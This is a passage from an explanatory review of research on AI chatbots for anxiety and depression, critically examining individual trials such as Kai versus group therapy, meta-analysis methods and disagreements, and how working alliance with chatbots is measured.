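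Another approach compares people who use a digital programme with the records of similar patients who saw a therapist. Palmer, Marshall and colleagues report in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* that a programme combining a conversational agent with human support was comparably effective. Matching can make the two groups alike in age, starting score and anything else in the records, but not in unrecorded factors such as how much someone wanted to try a digital treatment or how much spare time they had. Because the programme included human support, the software's contribution to the result is also unknown.

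Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, studied 90 young Chinese adults in three groups of 30. One group had text sessions with an AI, another had text sessions with psychology and psychiatry undergraduates, and the third had no treatment. The undergraduates had three months of training from the team and worked under a supervisor. Both treatments consisted of two one-hour sessions a week for four weeks. To equalise expectations, the team told participants in both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI. In interviews afterwards, nobody treated by an undergraduate reported having suspected a human.

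GAD-7 scores fell by 1.94 points with the chatbot and 3.57 with the students. Neither result was significantly better than no treatment in the intention-to-treat analysis. The chatbot's users improved only in the first two weeks, while the students' clients kept improving. Participants rated the benefit of their sessions at 64 out of 75 with the students and 54 with the chatbot. Everyone believed they were talking to software, so a general preference for human company can't explain the gap.

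The result for the human group depends on how three dropouts are counted. The researchers carried their starting scores forward. When they left those three out, the students did significantly better than no treatment (*p* = 0.009 instead of 0.091). The published averages fit only if all three were in the human group, because an average fall of 3.57 points across 30 people gives the same total as 3.96 points across the 27 who finished.

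The trial was also an exploratory analysis of part of a larger project, and its dates are puzzling. The paper dates the choice of entry criteria to April 2024, after the larger project had finished its initial data collection, but gives August to October as the trial period. Both treatments were probably weaker than they could have been, because the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model, and the undergraduates held back some of their warmth to pass as a machine.

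### Kai against group therapy

The most prominent comparison with human care is much larger and involves Kai, a commercial chatbot that runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage. Kai combines free conversation, written by a language model, with exercises from CBT and related therapies, a supportive message each morning and a guided reflection each evening. The service also includes human support. Software scans users' messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review those it flags. EurekAlert!, a site for research press releases, also describes a human support team on call around the clock.

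*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reported a trial with 995 distressed university students in Israel. A computer assigned 336 to the chatbot Kai for twelve weeks, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list. The therapy groups met weekly for 90 minutes with a licensed clinical psychologist and covered much the same techniques as Kai.

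After twelve weeks, anxiety on the GAD-7 had improved by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy (interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Depression on the PHQ-9 improved by 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, but did not differ significantly between Kai and group therapy once the researchers had adjusted for multiple tests. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between groups. Three months later, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), Kai still had a 1.65-point advantage over group therapy on anxiety.

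The April paper's abstract gives only the differences between groups, which suggest that a chatbot relieved anxiety better than a psychologist. That would be an important finding, but each group's scores point to a different interpretation.

### Two papers and one trial

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) reported those scores in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July. The paper describes 977 students, not 995, so a reader could take it for a second trial that confirms the first.

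| | April paper | July paper |
|---|---|---|
| Students with Kai, in group therapy, on the waiting list | 336, 331, 328 | 329, 324, 324 |
| Average age | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Anxiety, Kai's lead over group therapy | 2.17 points | 2.10 points |
| Anxiety, Kai's lead over the waiting list | 2.15 points | 2.08 points |
| Depression, Kai's lead over the waiting list | 1.99 points | 1.91 points |
| Kai users still active in week 12 | 61% | 61% |

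The registration shows that the July and April papers report the same trial. The July paper cites a record in ISRCTN, a public register of clinical trials. That record, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), gives a final enrolment of 995 and links to the April results. It describes two experiments, but only the first includes group therapy; the second compares Kai with individual counselling. According to the trial's protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), the team planned to enrol 984 students in the first experiment and 164 in the second, so the second could not have supplied 977 people in therapy groups. Shao and colleagues also count the April paper and an associated report on Kai as one study.

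The two papers on this trial differ by 18 in the number of students randomised. The July paper describes screening 1,032 people, excluding 55 and randomising the remaining 977, while the April paper has 995 randomised. Both numbers can't be right. The papers' results are so close that the discrepancy hardly affects them, but anyone who pools trials should include this one only once.

### Where Kai's lead on anxiety comes from

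The July paper gives the average GAD-7 score in each group:

| Group | Start | Twelve weeks | Change | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 | 8.78 |

Kai's users improved by 0.91 points, while people in group therapy worsened by 1.18. That worsening accounts for 56% of the 2.09-point gap between them, and the waiting list's worsening accounts for the same share of its gap with Kai. Depression scores changed similarly, with Kai's users improving by 0.92 points and the waiting list worsening by 0.99.

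Kai's lead over the waiting list can still reflect a real benefit. If anxiety was rising among Israeli students that summer, Kai did its users some good by keeping theirs from rising, and the average student scored about two points lower than they would have without it. Still, staying about the same while others get worse is quite a different experience from a two-point drop in anxiety.

Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, made a related objection in The Washington Times (2026). He accepted that the scores had improved, but doubted whether people felt less depressed or anxious. He is probably right about the change within Kai's own group, since 0.91 points is below even the 1.5 that moderately ill British patients needed before they said they felt better. People might have noticed a two-point rise if it had happened, but they can't compare their mood with how they would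 have felt that summer if it had.

The untreated group's average GAD-7 score rose by 1.2 points, although regression to the mean should have lowered it, because the researchers admitted only students with raised scores on a short screening test. If students in general average about 4 on the GAD-7 and scores twelve weeks apart correlate at 0.6, the expected fall is 0.4 × (7.5 − 4), or 1.4 points. Something therefore raised the group's average about 2.6 points above the expected level.

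Anat Shoshani, the lead author, points in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) to a prolonged period of national stress and regional instability. That is plausible, but one might expect danger and upheaval to raise post-traumatic stress scores too. In the July paper, those scores fell slightly in all three groups, including by about half a point on the waiting list.

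### The therapy groups as a rival

Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so Kai's lead over group therapy on that measure shows little more than its lead over no treatment. Group therapy did help with depression, with scores 1.25 points better than the waiting list. Kai's lead over it on depression shrank to 0.65 points (interval 0.01 to 1.30), which did not pass the researchers' stricter test of significance.

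Kai's users and the students in group therapy spent about the same amount of time in treatment, but Kai's users got more individual attention. They spent an average of 82 minutes a week on the program and could have a conversation entirely about themselves whenever they wanted. Students in group therapy attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, or about 77 minutes a week. Each group had about 20 members, so each student would have four and a half minutes to speak in a 90-minute session if they shared the time equally and the psychologist said nothing. Some students in the groups also complained about the commute and the fixed hour.

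Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that the two treatments differed in access, timing and personalisation, and that these differences, rather than the content of the treatment, may explain part of the result. That may not matter to a university choosing between this chatbot and this kind of group, since convenience is part of what it would be buying. But the trial can't support a general claim that AI treats anxiety better than therapists do. It did not test individual therapy, or groups small enough for everyone to talk at length.

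People in the same therapy group also share a psychologist and influence one another, so 324 students in roughly sixteen groups provide less information than 324 independent students. If 5% of the variation in scores came from group membership, the therapy arm would provide as much information as about 166 independent students. The published analysis contains no mention of this effect. Allowing for it would widen the interval for anxiety by perhaps a fifth, far too little to change the conclusion.

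### Complete data and late registration

The July paper reports post-treatment scores for all 977 students, so apparently none of them missed the questionnaire, even though 39% of Kai's users had stopped using it after twelve weeks and more than a quarter of the students in group therapy had attended fewer than ten sessions. The trial's protocol had allowed for 20% to drop out. By comparison, Kuta and colleagues lost over a third of their participants in three weeks.

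Students earned academic credit for taking part, which may have kept them answering. The protocol also planned to estimate missing scores by multiple imputation, and the tables might include those estimates. More worryingly, the 977 may be only the students who finished, in which case the analysis would leave out those who dropped out. The credit did not keep students answering through the three-month follow-up, when only 629 of the 977 replied. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports a loss of about 35% in each group. Equal losses are reassuring, but people may have left the three groups for different reasons.

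The number of men also differs unexpectedly between the groups, with 147 using Kai, 172 in group therapy and 161 on the waiting list. According to the July paper, a computer randomised men and women separately, in blocks, which normally gives each group nearly the same number of men. Unusually large blocks could produce such a gap, as could removing people after randomisation, which would weaken the comparison. The imbalance isn't large enough to explain the anxiety result, and the analysis adjusts for gender, but it is another reason to want a full account of who entered and left the trial.

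The reported dates conflict, and if the April paper's are correct, the team registered the trial after every student had joined. The April paper dates the trial from 1 April to 27 October 2025, and the July paper dates the start of data collection to 10 April. The registration is dated 12 May and lists 10 May as the day the first student enrolled. Each student needed twelve weeks of treatment and three more months before the last questionnaire, so to finish by 27 October, the last student must have started by about 4 May.

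Late registration is less serious here than it sounds, because the researchers chose their main outcomes before any final scores existed. Nobody could have completed twelve weeks of treatment before 24 June. But they did not report substance use, one of the six primary outcomes they had registered, which they had predicted Kai would reduce more than group therapy would. The April paper names only the other five as its primary outcomes. The researchers also added the later follow-up, since the plan mentioned questionnaires only at the start and after three months, when treatment ended.

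### The company's role and the authors' explanations

HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes Shoshani as a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the program. The study was registered as self-funded, with no external financial support. A research assistant with no ties to the company carried out the randomisation, and the people who analysed the data did not know which group was which. These precautions guard against bias in the assignment and analysis, but not in the choice of comparison treatment, which made the headline possible. A team that wanted to give human therapy its best chance would be unlikely to treat people in groups of 20.

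Shoshani told HCPLive that she would interpret the anxiety result cautiously and would not describe AI as better than therapy. Her main explanation is that anxiety tends to spike late at night or just before an exam, when Kai is available and a weekly group is not. She and her colleagues add that Kai adapted to each student, whereas the groups followed a shared plan, and that some people may disclose more to a program because they don't fear being judged. She also suggests that one session a week may not have been enough for some students during a long period of stress.

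These ideas could explain why Kai did better than the waiting list. They are less convincing as explanations of the group therapy results, since poor timing might weaken group therapy but shouldn't eliminate its effect on anxiety while leaving its effect on depression intact. The trial can't separate the explanations, because Kai combined availability, personalisation and privacy. Researchers could test the role of availability fairly simply by giving everyone Kai but letting half of them use it only at a fixed hour each week.

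The second experiment in the registration, which includes individual counselling, would be a better test of the claim about therapists, but it would still be small. Its 164 students would be split into three groups of about 55, so the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.53 standard deviations between Kai and a counsellor.

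## What the pooled trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average. The average is more precise than any single trial, but it keeps any flaw the trials share. By late 2026 there were many meta-analyses of chatbot trials, and their averages ranged from almost no effect to a moderate one.

### How reviewers weight the trials

Reviewers usually give each trial a weight equal to 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard error), so that precise trials count for more:

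pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

Two of the ten trials in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) show how weighting affects a pooled result. A trial in Malawi, with 487 people in the analysis, found an effect on depression of 0.07 (interval −0.11 to 0.25). A trial of XiaoNan with 63 Chinese students found 0.95 (0.43 to 1.47). The intervals imply standard errors of 0.092 and 0.265, so the weights, which are the inverse of the squared standard errors, are about 119 and 14. The weighted average is 0.16, close to the Malawi result. Yuan and colleagues report these benefits as negative numbers because lower scores are better, while other reviewers report them as positive numbers.

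That calculation assumes that both trials estimate the same true effect and differ only by chance, which is hard to believe when the chatbots and users differ. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between trials. It estimates the variance of the true effect, written τ², and adds it to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights. With Yuan and colleagues' τ² estimate of 0.077, the weights become 11.7 and 6.8. The small trial's share of the total weight rises from a tenth to more than a third, which raises the average to 0.39.

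Across ten trials, Yuan and colleagues report an average effect on depression of 0.40, but 0.25 for the scripted chatbots and 0.27 for the generative ones. No average of those two numbers can be 0.40, so the subgroup figures were probably calculated without the between-trial variance. Without it, the ten trials average about 0.25. The overall figure is higher because the small trials, which tended to find larger effects, count for more in it.

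### Heterogeneity and prediction intervals

Reviewers describe disagreement between trials with a statistic called I², the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. They first calculate Q, which adds up each trial's squared distance from the average, measured in standard errors. If only chance were at work, Q would be about one less than the number of trials. Yuan and colleagues' subgroup figures for depression imply a Q of 28.1 for ten trials:

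I² = (28.1 − 9) / 28.1 = 68%

A high I² means that the trials' results differ by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't measure how much the effects vary in practice. A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would probably fall. In Yuan and colleagues' review, the interval for depression runs from 0.34 in the comparison group's favour to 1.15 in the chatbot's. The average benefit is fairly certain, but a health service that adopts another CBT chatbot could see a large improvement or none.

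### Risk of bias and certainty

Pooling reduces random error but not bias. If participants' knowledge of their group inflates every trial's effect by 0.15, the pooled average is also 0.15 too high. Adding more trials narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this error.

Reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias, usually with a tool that covers randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, rated 35 of 39 trials at high risk. Du and colleagues rated only one of 13 randomised trials at high risk on any point. They gave it that rating because 72% of its participants had dropped out.

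The two teams seem to have judged outcome measurement in these trials differently. Sohn and colleagues marked trials down most often for this, because participants rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in. Du and colleagues considered the risk of bias low because the questionnaires were validated. Sohn and colleagues' judgement is more convincing, because a user's optimism can still affect their answers to a validated questionnaire.

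A second rating, GRADE, describes how much confidence the evidence as a whole deserves, from high to very low. It takes account of risk of bias, inconsistency between trials, indirectness (trials of somewhat different people or treatments), imprecision and publication bias (*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*). Yuan and colleagues rated the evidence low for depression and anxiety. Shao and colleagues rated it low for comparisons with weak controls and very low for comparisons with another chatbot.

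### Twenty trials of generative chatbots

The newest review of generative chatbots appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. Yesil (2026) summarises its results in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*. The reviewers screened 19,475 records and kept 20 randomised trials. They rated 14 trials at high risk of bias, four as raising some concerns and two at low risk. The GRADE certainty of the evidence was low to very low.

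Depression improved by 0.21 standard deviations more with the chatbots than in the comparison groups (*g* = −0.21, interval −0.41 to −0.02; negative values favour the chatbots). The advantage for anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations, and its interval included zero (*g* = −0.14, −0.31 to 0.02). I², the share of variation between trial results not attributed to chance, was 63% for both outcomes. Unpleasant feelings in general eased moderately, but pleasant feelings did not increase significantly.

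With a standard deviation of 5 points, the depression result of 0.21 standard deviations is about one point on the PHQ-9, a change few people would notice in themselves.

The reviewers then recalculated the depression interval by the Hartung-Knapp method, and it widened to between −0.46 and 0.04. An ordinary random-effects interval treats the estimated variance between trials as exact and extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. The Hartung-Knapp method bases the standard error on how widely the trial results scatter, and replaces 1.96 with a multiplier that depends on the number of trials (2.09 for 20 trials, 4.30 for three). If all 20 trials measured depression, the larger multiplier explains only about a quarter of the widening, and the scatter explains the rest.

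The best estimate is still one point, but the plausible range now runs from 2.3 points better to 0.2 points worse, so the trials no longer rule out an average effect of zero. The wider interval is safer to rely on when trials are few and differ this much, and Sohn and colleagues and Shao and colleagues used the same method for their main results. With this method, Yuan and colleagues' result for depression still favours the chatbots, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.66.

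The evidence doesn't establish whether generative chatbots reduce depression more than scripted ones. In Du and colleagues' comparison, generative chatbots did 0.10 better, but the interval ran from 0.57 worse to 0.75 better, so either type could have a sizeable advantage. Yesil, a physician who runs a health AI company, concludes that health systems risk paying extra for language models when simpler programs do equally well, but this comparison doesn't establish that they do equally well.

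### The other reviews

The average effect on depression has changed little since the first large reviews. Sohn and colleagues report that a 2023 review by He and colleagues, which pooled many kinds of conversational programs, found effects of 0.29 for depression and 0.27 for generalised anxiety. Sohn and colleagues' own search ended in October 2025, and they found effects of 0.31 and 0.28. Two other reviews, from 2023 and 2024, found much higher average effects for depression, 0.64 and 0.82.

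In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot and brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Review | Trials pooled for depression | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots, summarised by Yesil | Up to 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| CBT chatbots, Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| University students, weak controls, Shao and colleagues | 3 | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
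| University students, another chatbot as control, Shao and colleagues | 2 | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) | −0.19 (−0.94 to 0.56) |
| Scripted chatbots, Du and colleagues | 8 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Generative chatbots, Du and colleagues | 3 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Chatbots of any kind, Sohn and colleagues | 38 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |

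Most of the intervals for depression overlap widely, so those estimates differ less than they appear to. The estimates for anxiety do conflict, because the largest benefit in Yuan and colleagues' interval is 0.15 and the smallest in Shao and colleagues' is 0.27.

### Which trials get in

Much of the conflict over anxiety probably comes from one trial. Shao and colleagues pooled only trials that reported plain averages and standard deviations at the end of treatment, which excluded the first trials of Woebot and XiaoNan. That left three trials for depression and four for anxiety, including the Kai trial, whose chatbot and waiting-list groups contained 664 students, probably about two-thirds of everyone in the depression analysis. The pooled result therefore largely repeats the Kai result, including the unexplained rise in symptoms in its waiting-list group. The I² of 0% for three trials is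 weak evidence that they agree, because so few trials can't reveal much disagreement.

Yuan and colleagues repeated their search in August 2026, but their ten trials include neither Kai nor Therabot. They suggest that anxiety didn't improve because only one of the ten chatbots used exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear. This is plausible because exposure is a central part of treatment for many anxiety disorders, but one trial isn't enough to test it.

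Sohn and colleagues included trials of chatbots built for any purpose, as long as the trial measured depression or anxiety. Their 39 trials include one of a program that taught women about fertility, one of a program that helped people manage diabetes and one of a program that coached people with Parkinson's disease in smiling and speaking. These programs were unlikely to do much for depression, and many of the participants had little depression to begin with. The effect on depression was 0.64 in trials of people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in trials of people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in the rest.

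Sohn and colleagues warn that regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, but that seems unlikely because the comparison groups regress too. The floor effect is a better explanation. Trials of more severely affected people may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker comparison groups.

The two reviews classify some of the same trials differently. Yuan and colleagues class a Woebot trial with new mothers as clinical, whereas Sohn and colleagues describe the same women as a general postpartum population. Yuan and colleagues also call XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot, generative and XiaoNan scripted, while Sohn and colleagues do the reverse. One review has only two generative trials and the other has eight, so reclassifying a single trial can change a comparison between generative and scripted chatbots.

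### Which comparison groups they mix

In Yuan and colleagues' review, the effect of chatbots on depression was 0.53 against books, 0.19 against waiting lists and 0.09 against usual care, although the largest effect would be expected against waiting lists. This does not show that a book is worse than nothing, because four of the five trials with books were small and involved young adults, while the waiting-list trials include the large one from Malawi, which found almost no effect.

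Those four trials are also the review's entire "young" group, in which chatbots appeared to work much better than in the middle-aged group (0.58 against 0.17, a significant difference). The review counted the Malawi trial as middle-aged, although its own table gives the participants' age as 18 to 29. Moving that trial to the young group brings both averages to about 0.25 and eliminates the age difference.

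Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between types of comparison group, and Du and colleagues reported similar figures for scripted chatbots compared with no treatment (0.29) and with books (0.24). The comparison group may still matter, because Du and colleagues' interval for books is wide (−0.98 to 1.45) and the trials being compared also differ in their chatbots, users and length. Trials that randomise people to several comparison groups at once provide better evidence on this question.

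### Errors in the data

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a review of 11 trials, reports an average effect of 0.46 (interval −0.10 to 1.02). The interval includes zero, so the reported *p*-value of .01 can't be right; it should be about .10.

Leaving out the first Woebot trial lowered that review's I² from 87% to 60%. This is odd, because the trial's published effect of 0.44 is almost the same as the average, and removing a typical trial shouldn't make the others agree better. The drop suggests that the reviewers entered an effect of around 3 for this trial. They could have got such a number by mistaking the Woebot paper's standard errors for standard deviations, which are several times larger. Shao and colleagues' rule for admitting data was meant to prevent this error. If the reviewers did make it, their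 average is too high.

Dropout also affects a pooled result when reviewers count only the people who stayed. The Woebot trial randomised 70 people, but Yuan and colleagues count only the 56 who answered the final questionnaire. For the Malawi trial, Sohn and colleagues' table lists 836 participants, while Yuan and colleagues list 487.

### Missing trials

If researchers publish encouraging small trials but not disappointing ones, the average effect in the published trials is too high. Reviewers look for signs of this with a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's effect against its precision. Without this bias, small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and Egger's test checks whether they do.

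For depression, the test showed such a lean in Sohn and colleagues' review (*p* = .002) and in Yuan and colleagues' (*p* = .031). For anxiety, Sohn and colleagues found no significant lean. Du and colleagues found none overall, but with 15 studies they could easily have missed one. They also calculated that it would take 920 unpublished studies with no effect to overturn their result. That calculation concerns only whether the average effect differs from zero, and a handful of missing trials could still halve a small effect.

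A funnel plot can be lopsided even when no trials are missing, because small trials may recruit more distressed people or supervise them more closely. Egger's test is also less reliable when trials differ as much as these do, and when Yuan and colleagues used a method that estimates how many trials are missing, it found none. Still, the gap between 0.25 and 0.40 in their review shows how much the result depends on the small trials. For depression, the true effect is probably nearer the lower end of the published averages.

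### After three months

According to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, a 2024 review by Zhong and colleagues covered 18 trials with 3,477 people and found short-term effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. The 2024 review found no substantial effect on either at three months. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a preprint by Suhas BN, Andrew Sherrill and colleagues, cites it and asserts that short-term improvements do not persist. But only two of the 18 trials are listed with a three-month follow-up, which is too few to show that a benefit of this size has disappeared.

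He and colleagues' 2023 review of 32 trials and 6,089 people was less categorical. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* reports that the effects in that review were not consistently maintained at longer follow-up. Yuan and colleagues had two trials with one-month follow-up and two with three-month follow-up, and chose not to pool them. The November 2026 review of generative chatbots also found little follow-up beyond three months.

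Some of the best long-term evidence comes from individual trials. The Mexican trial of Mindsurf still found a benefit at six months, although the women could use the app throughout, and most of Kai's advantage on anxiety remained three months after treatment ended. These results suggest that the benefit can last, but they don't show that it usually does.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

In a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*, Hua, Siddals, Ma and others sorted 160 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2024 into three levels: technical tests of the software, pilot studies of whether people will use it, and tests of clinical efficacy, or whether symptoms fall. Of the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% tested efficacy and 77% were still at an early stage of validation. Across chatbots of all kinds, 47% of studies tested efficacy. Articles about AI therapy often state that only 16% of language-model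 chatbots have been properly tested. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) traced that number to the review through the preprint by BN and colleagues.

The 16% is thus a share of published studies. BN and colleagues present it instead as a share of "interventions" and call the testing "rigorous", a word the review's abstract doesn't apply to those studies. Five papers about one chatbot count five times in the original figure, and a popular app that nobody has studied doesn't count at all. The figure also reflects only whether researchers measured symptoms, not what they found. SmarterArticles argues that the share of products tested must be even lower, since most commercial apps never reach the academic literature. This inference is likely correct, but it isn't based on a count of products.

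Such percentages also depend on which other papers reviewers count. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of 55 papers on language models in mental health care, found that four of them, or 7%, measured effects on treatment. Excluding the 14 reviews, surveys and opinion pieces, which could not have tested a treatment, raises the share to 10%.

A low percentage is also to be expected for a new technology, because technical tests come first. Hua and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the Therabot and Kai results appeared. The November 2026 review includes 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots, so the shortage of trials is less severe than one would infer from the 16%. Only two of the 20 had a low risk of bias, however, so good trials are still scarce.

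### Alliance with generative and scripted chatbots

In the November 2026 review, generative chatbots engaged users better than scripted ones and showed more empathy, but they had no advantage in therapeutic alliance over active comparison groups that also involved conversation. These findings partly support the idea that a language model might help most with the relationship, since it can respond to what a user has just written. Du and colleagues suggest that the limited language of scripted programs often hinders an alliance.

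Yesil gives no effect size for alliance, so the scores may have been nearly equal or too uncertain to show a difference. If they were nearly equal, empathy and alliance may be less closely connected than they seem. Warmer replies could strengthen the bond, but a scripted program that sets a clear exercise each day may do just as well on agreed goals and tasks.

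## The Working Alliance Inventory and the scores chatbots receive

Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, divided the alliance into goals, tasks and bond. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) restated ideas that psychoanalysts had developed about their own patients, because he wanted one concept that would fit every kind of psychotherapy. Researchers still use his definition when they ask users to rate a chatbot with a questionnaire that other psychologists based on it.

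### Goals, tasks and bond

Patient and therapist agree on goals when they want the same change. Psychoanalysts ask patients to accept that their own ways of thinking and feeling contribute to their unhappiness, and Bordin thought that people who were hungry or in danger could take little interest in that. Behaviour therapists aim to change particular actions, a goal he expected people under economic strain to accept more readily.

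Tasks are what the patient and therapist each do to reach the goal. A patient in psychoanalysis says whatever comes to mind, while a patient in behaviour therapy might keep a daily count of assertive acts. Bordin believed that a task works better when the therapist links it vividly to what the patient feels is wrong.

The bond is the trust and attachment between client and therapist, and it varies with the kind of work they do. A therapist who gives a client a form for recording daily behaviour develops a different bond from one who shares personal feelings, though not necessarily a weaker one. People also care more about liking each other if they expect to meet three times a week for years. For the student whose friend ignored her message, the goal might be to worry less about friendships, the task is to write down evidence for and against her thought, and the bond is whatever trust she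 has in the program.

Bordin proposed that a therapy's effectiveness depends partly, and perhaps entirely, on the strength of the alliance. He conceded that the idea was too new to have much direct evidence. He also expected alliances to form outside therapy, for example between teachers and students, and remarked in a footnote that prison staff and inmates usually reach an understanding that keeps upset to a minimum. This breadth makes it easier to extend the concept to software, although all his examples are relationships between people.

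### How the questionnaire works

In 1989 Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), which has 36 statements, twelve for each of Bordin's three parts. Respondents rate how often each statement is true, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"), so totals run from 36 to 252, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago. The inventory has matching forms for the patient and the therapist. In the examples in *Therapeutic Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, each rates whether the other appreciates them.

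In 2006, Robert Hatcher and Arthur Gillaspy cut the inventory to a twelve-item short revised form, the WAI-SR, with four items each on bond, goals and tasks. One bond item concerns whether the therapist appreciates the patient, one goal item concerns whether the two are working towards goals they agreed on, and one task item concerns whether the work gives the patient new ways of looking at the problem. The version in WorldVistA's *WAI-SR (53) MH TEST/SURVEY SPEC (601.712)*, a specification for medical records software, has five possible answers, from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always").

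Researchers usually average the answers, as in the plan for a German therapy trial, *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder*. Suppose a patient gives these ratings:

bond: (4 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 4.00

goals: (3 + 4 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 3.25

tasks: (3 + 3 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.75

overall: (16 + 13 + 11) / 12 = 3.33

The overall score doesn't show that this patient likes the therapist but doubts the exercises. Someone who gave similar answers to all twelve items could also score 3.33.

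Scoring varies between studies. In *The working alliance in stuttering treatment*, the researchers used seven possible answers for the same twelve items and added them up, for a maximum of 84. An average of 3.6 is above the middle of a scale from 1 to 5 but below the middle of a scale from 1 to 7. A rough conversion is possible:

five-point score ≈ 1 + (seven-point score − 1) × 4/6

This formula converts 5.5 out of 7 to 4.0 out of 5. It assumes that people spread their answers the same way over both scales, which they may not do when the labels differ.

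### Rewording it for a program

Researchers usually adapt the inventory by replacing the therapist with the program's name. For *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) asked users to rate statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me." They changed the task item about what the patient is doing "in therapy" to one about what the user is doing "with Woebot", and a goal item referred to "this program". Users answered inside the app, where the questions appeared as messages from Woebot. This may have led users to answer more kindly, as a patient might if the therapist stayed in the room and read the questions aloud instead of leaving the patient to fill in the form alone.

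Some teams also drop items. Woebot's makers used only the four bond items when they compared the generative and scripted versions of the program, so that trial has no scores for goals or tasks.

No chatbot study uses the therapist form, because a program has no opinion of its user to report. *Responsible Relations*, a review of psychotherapy by text, found that 17 of the 19 studies that used some version of the WAI with human therapists also collected only the client's ratings.

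Respondents sometimes find that the inventory's items don't apply to their conversation with a chatbot. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians played patients in 120 text interviews with two AI systems, then filled in the WAI-SR. They could mark an item as not applicable, and after 50 of the interviews they marked all twelve that way. They commented that items about working together on long-term goals made little sense for a single diagnostic interview. The ratings they did give averaged about 2.5 for both systems. The number of sessions and the purpose of the conversation can therefore affect the score considerably, whatever the user thinks of the software.

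### An exercise coach, Woebot and Wysa

Chatbot alliance research began with a month-long experiment, reported in 2005 by Timothy Bickmore, Rosalind Picard and a colleague, in which an animated coach encouraged people to be more active. One version of the coach made small talk and expressed empathy, while the other gave the same coaching without the social behaviour. Users of the sociable version reported a stronger working alliance and more desire to continue. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, cite this work as early evidence that people can form an alliance with an automated system. The 2005 experiment randomly assigned people to one of two designs and compared the results, which the large app studies that followed did not do.

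Users in the first Woebot trial in 2017 made comments such as "felt like a real person that showed concern", but the researchers did not measure the alliance. Darcy and colleagues later measured it in people who registered for the app between November 2019 and August 2020. Woebot offered the questionnaire three to five days after registration. Of 177,212 eligible users, 36,070 completed it along with a two-item depression screen, and 55% of those screened positive for depression. They averaged 3.36 overall, with 3.84 for bond, 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks.

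Users rated Woebot much higher on bond than on tasks. They gave their highest rating, 4.20, to the statement that they and Woebot respected each other, and their lowest, 2.53, to the statement that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change. The low rating may be reasonable after only a few days of five- to ten-minute conversations. Bond scores hardly varied with depression (*r* = −0.04), and users with the most severe screening score averaged 3.78.

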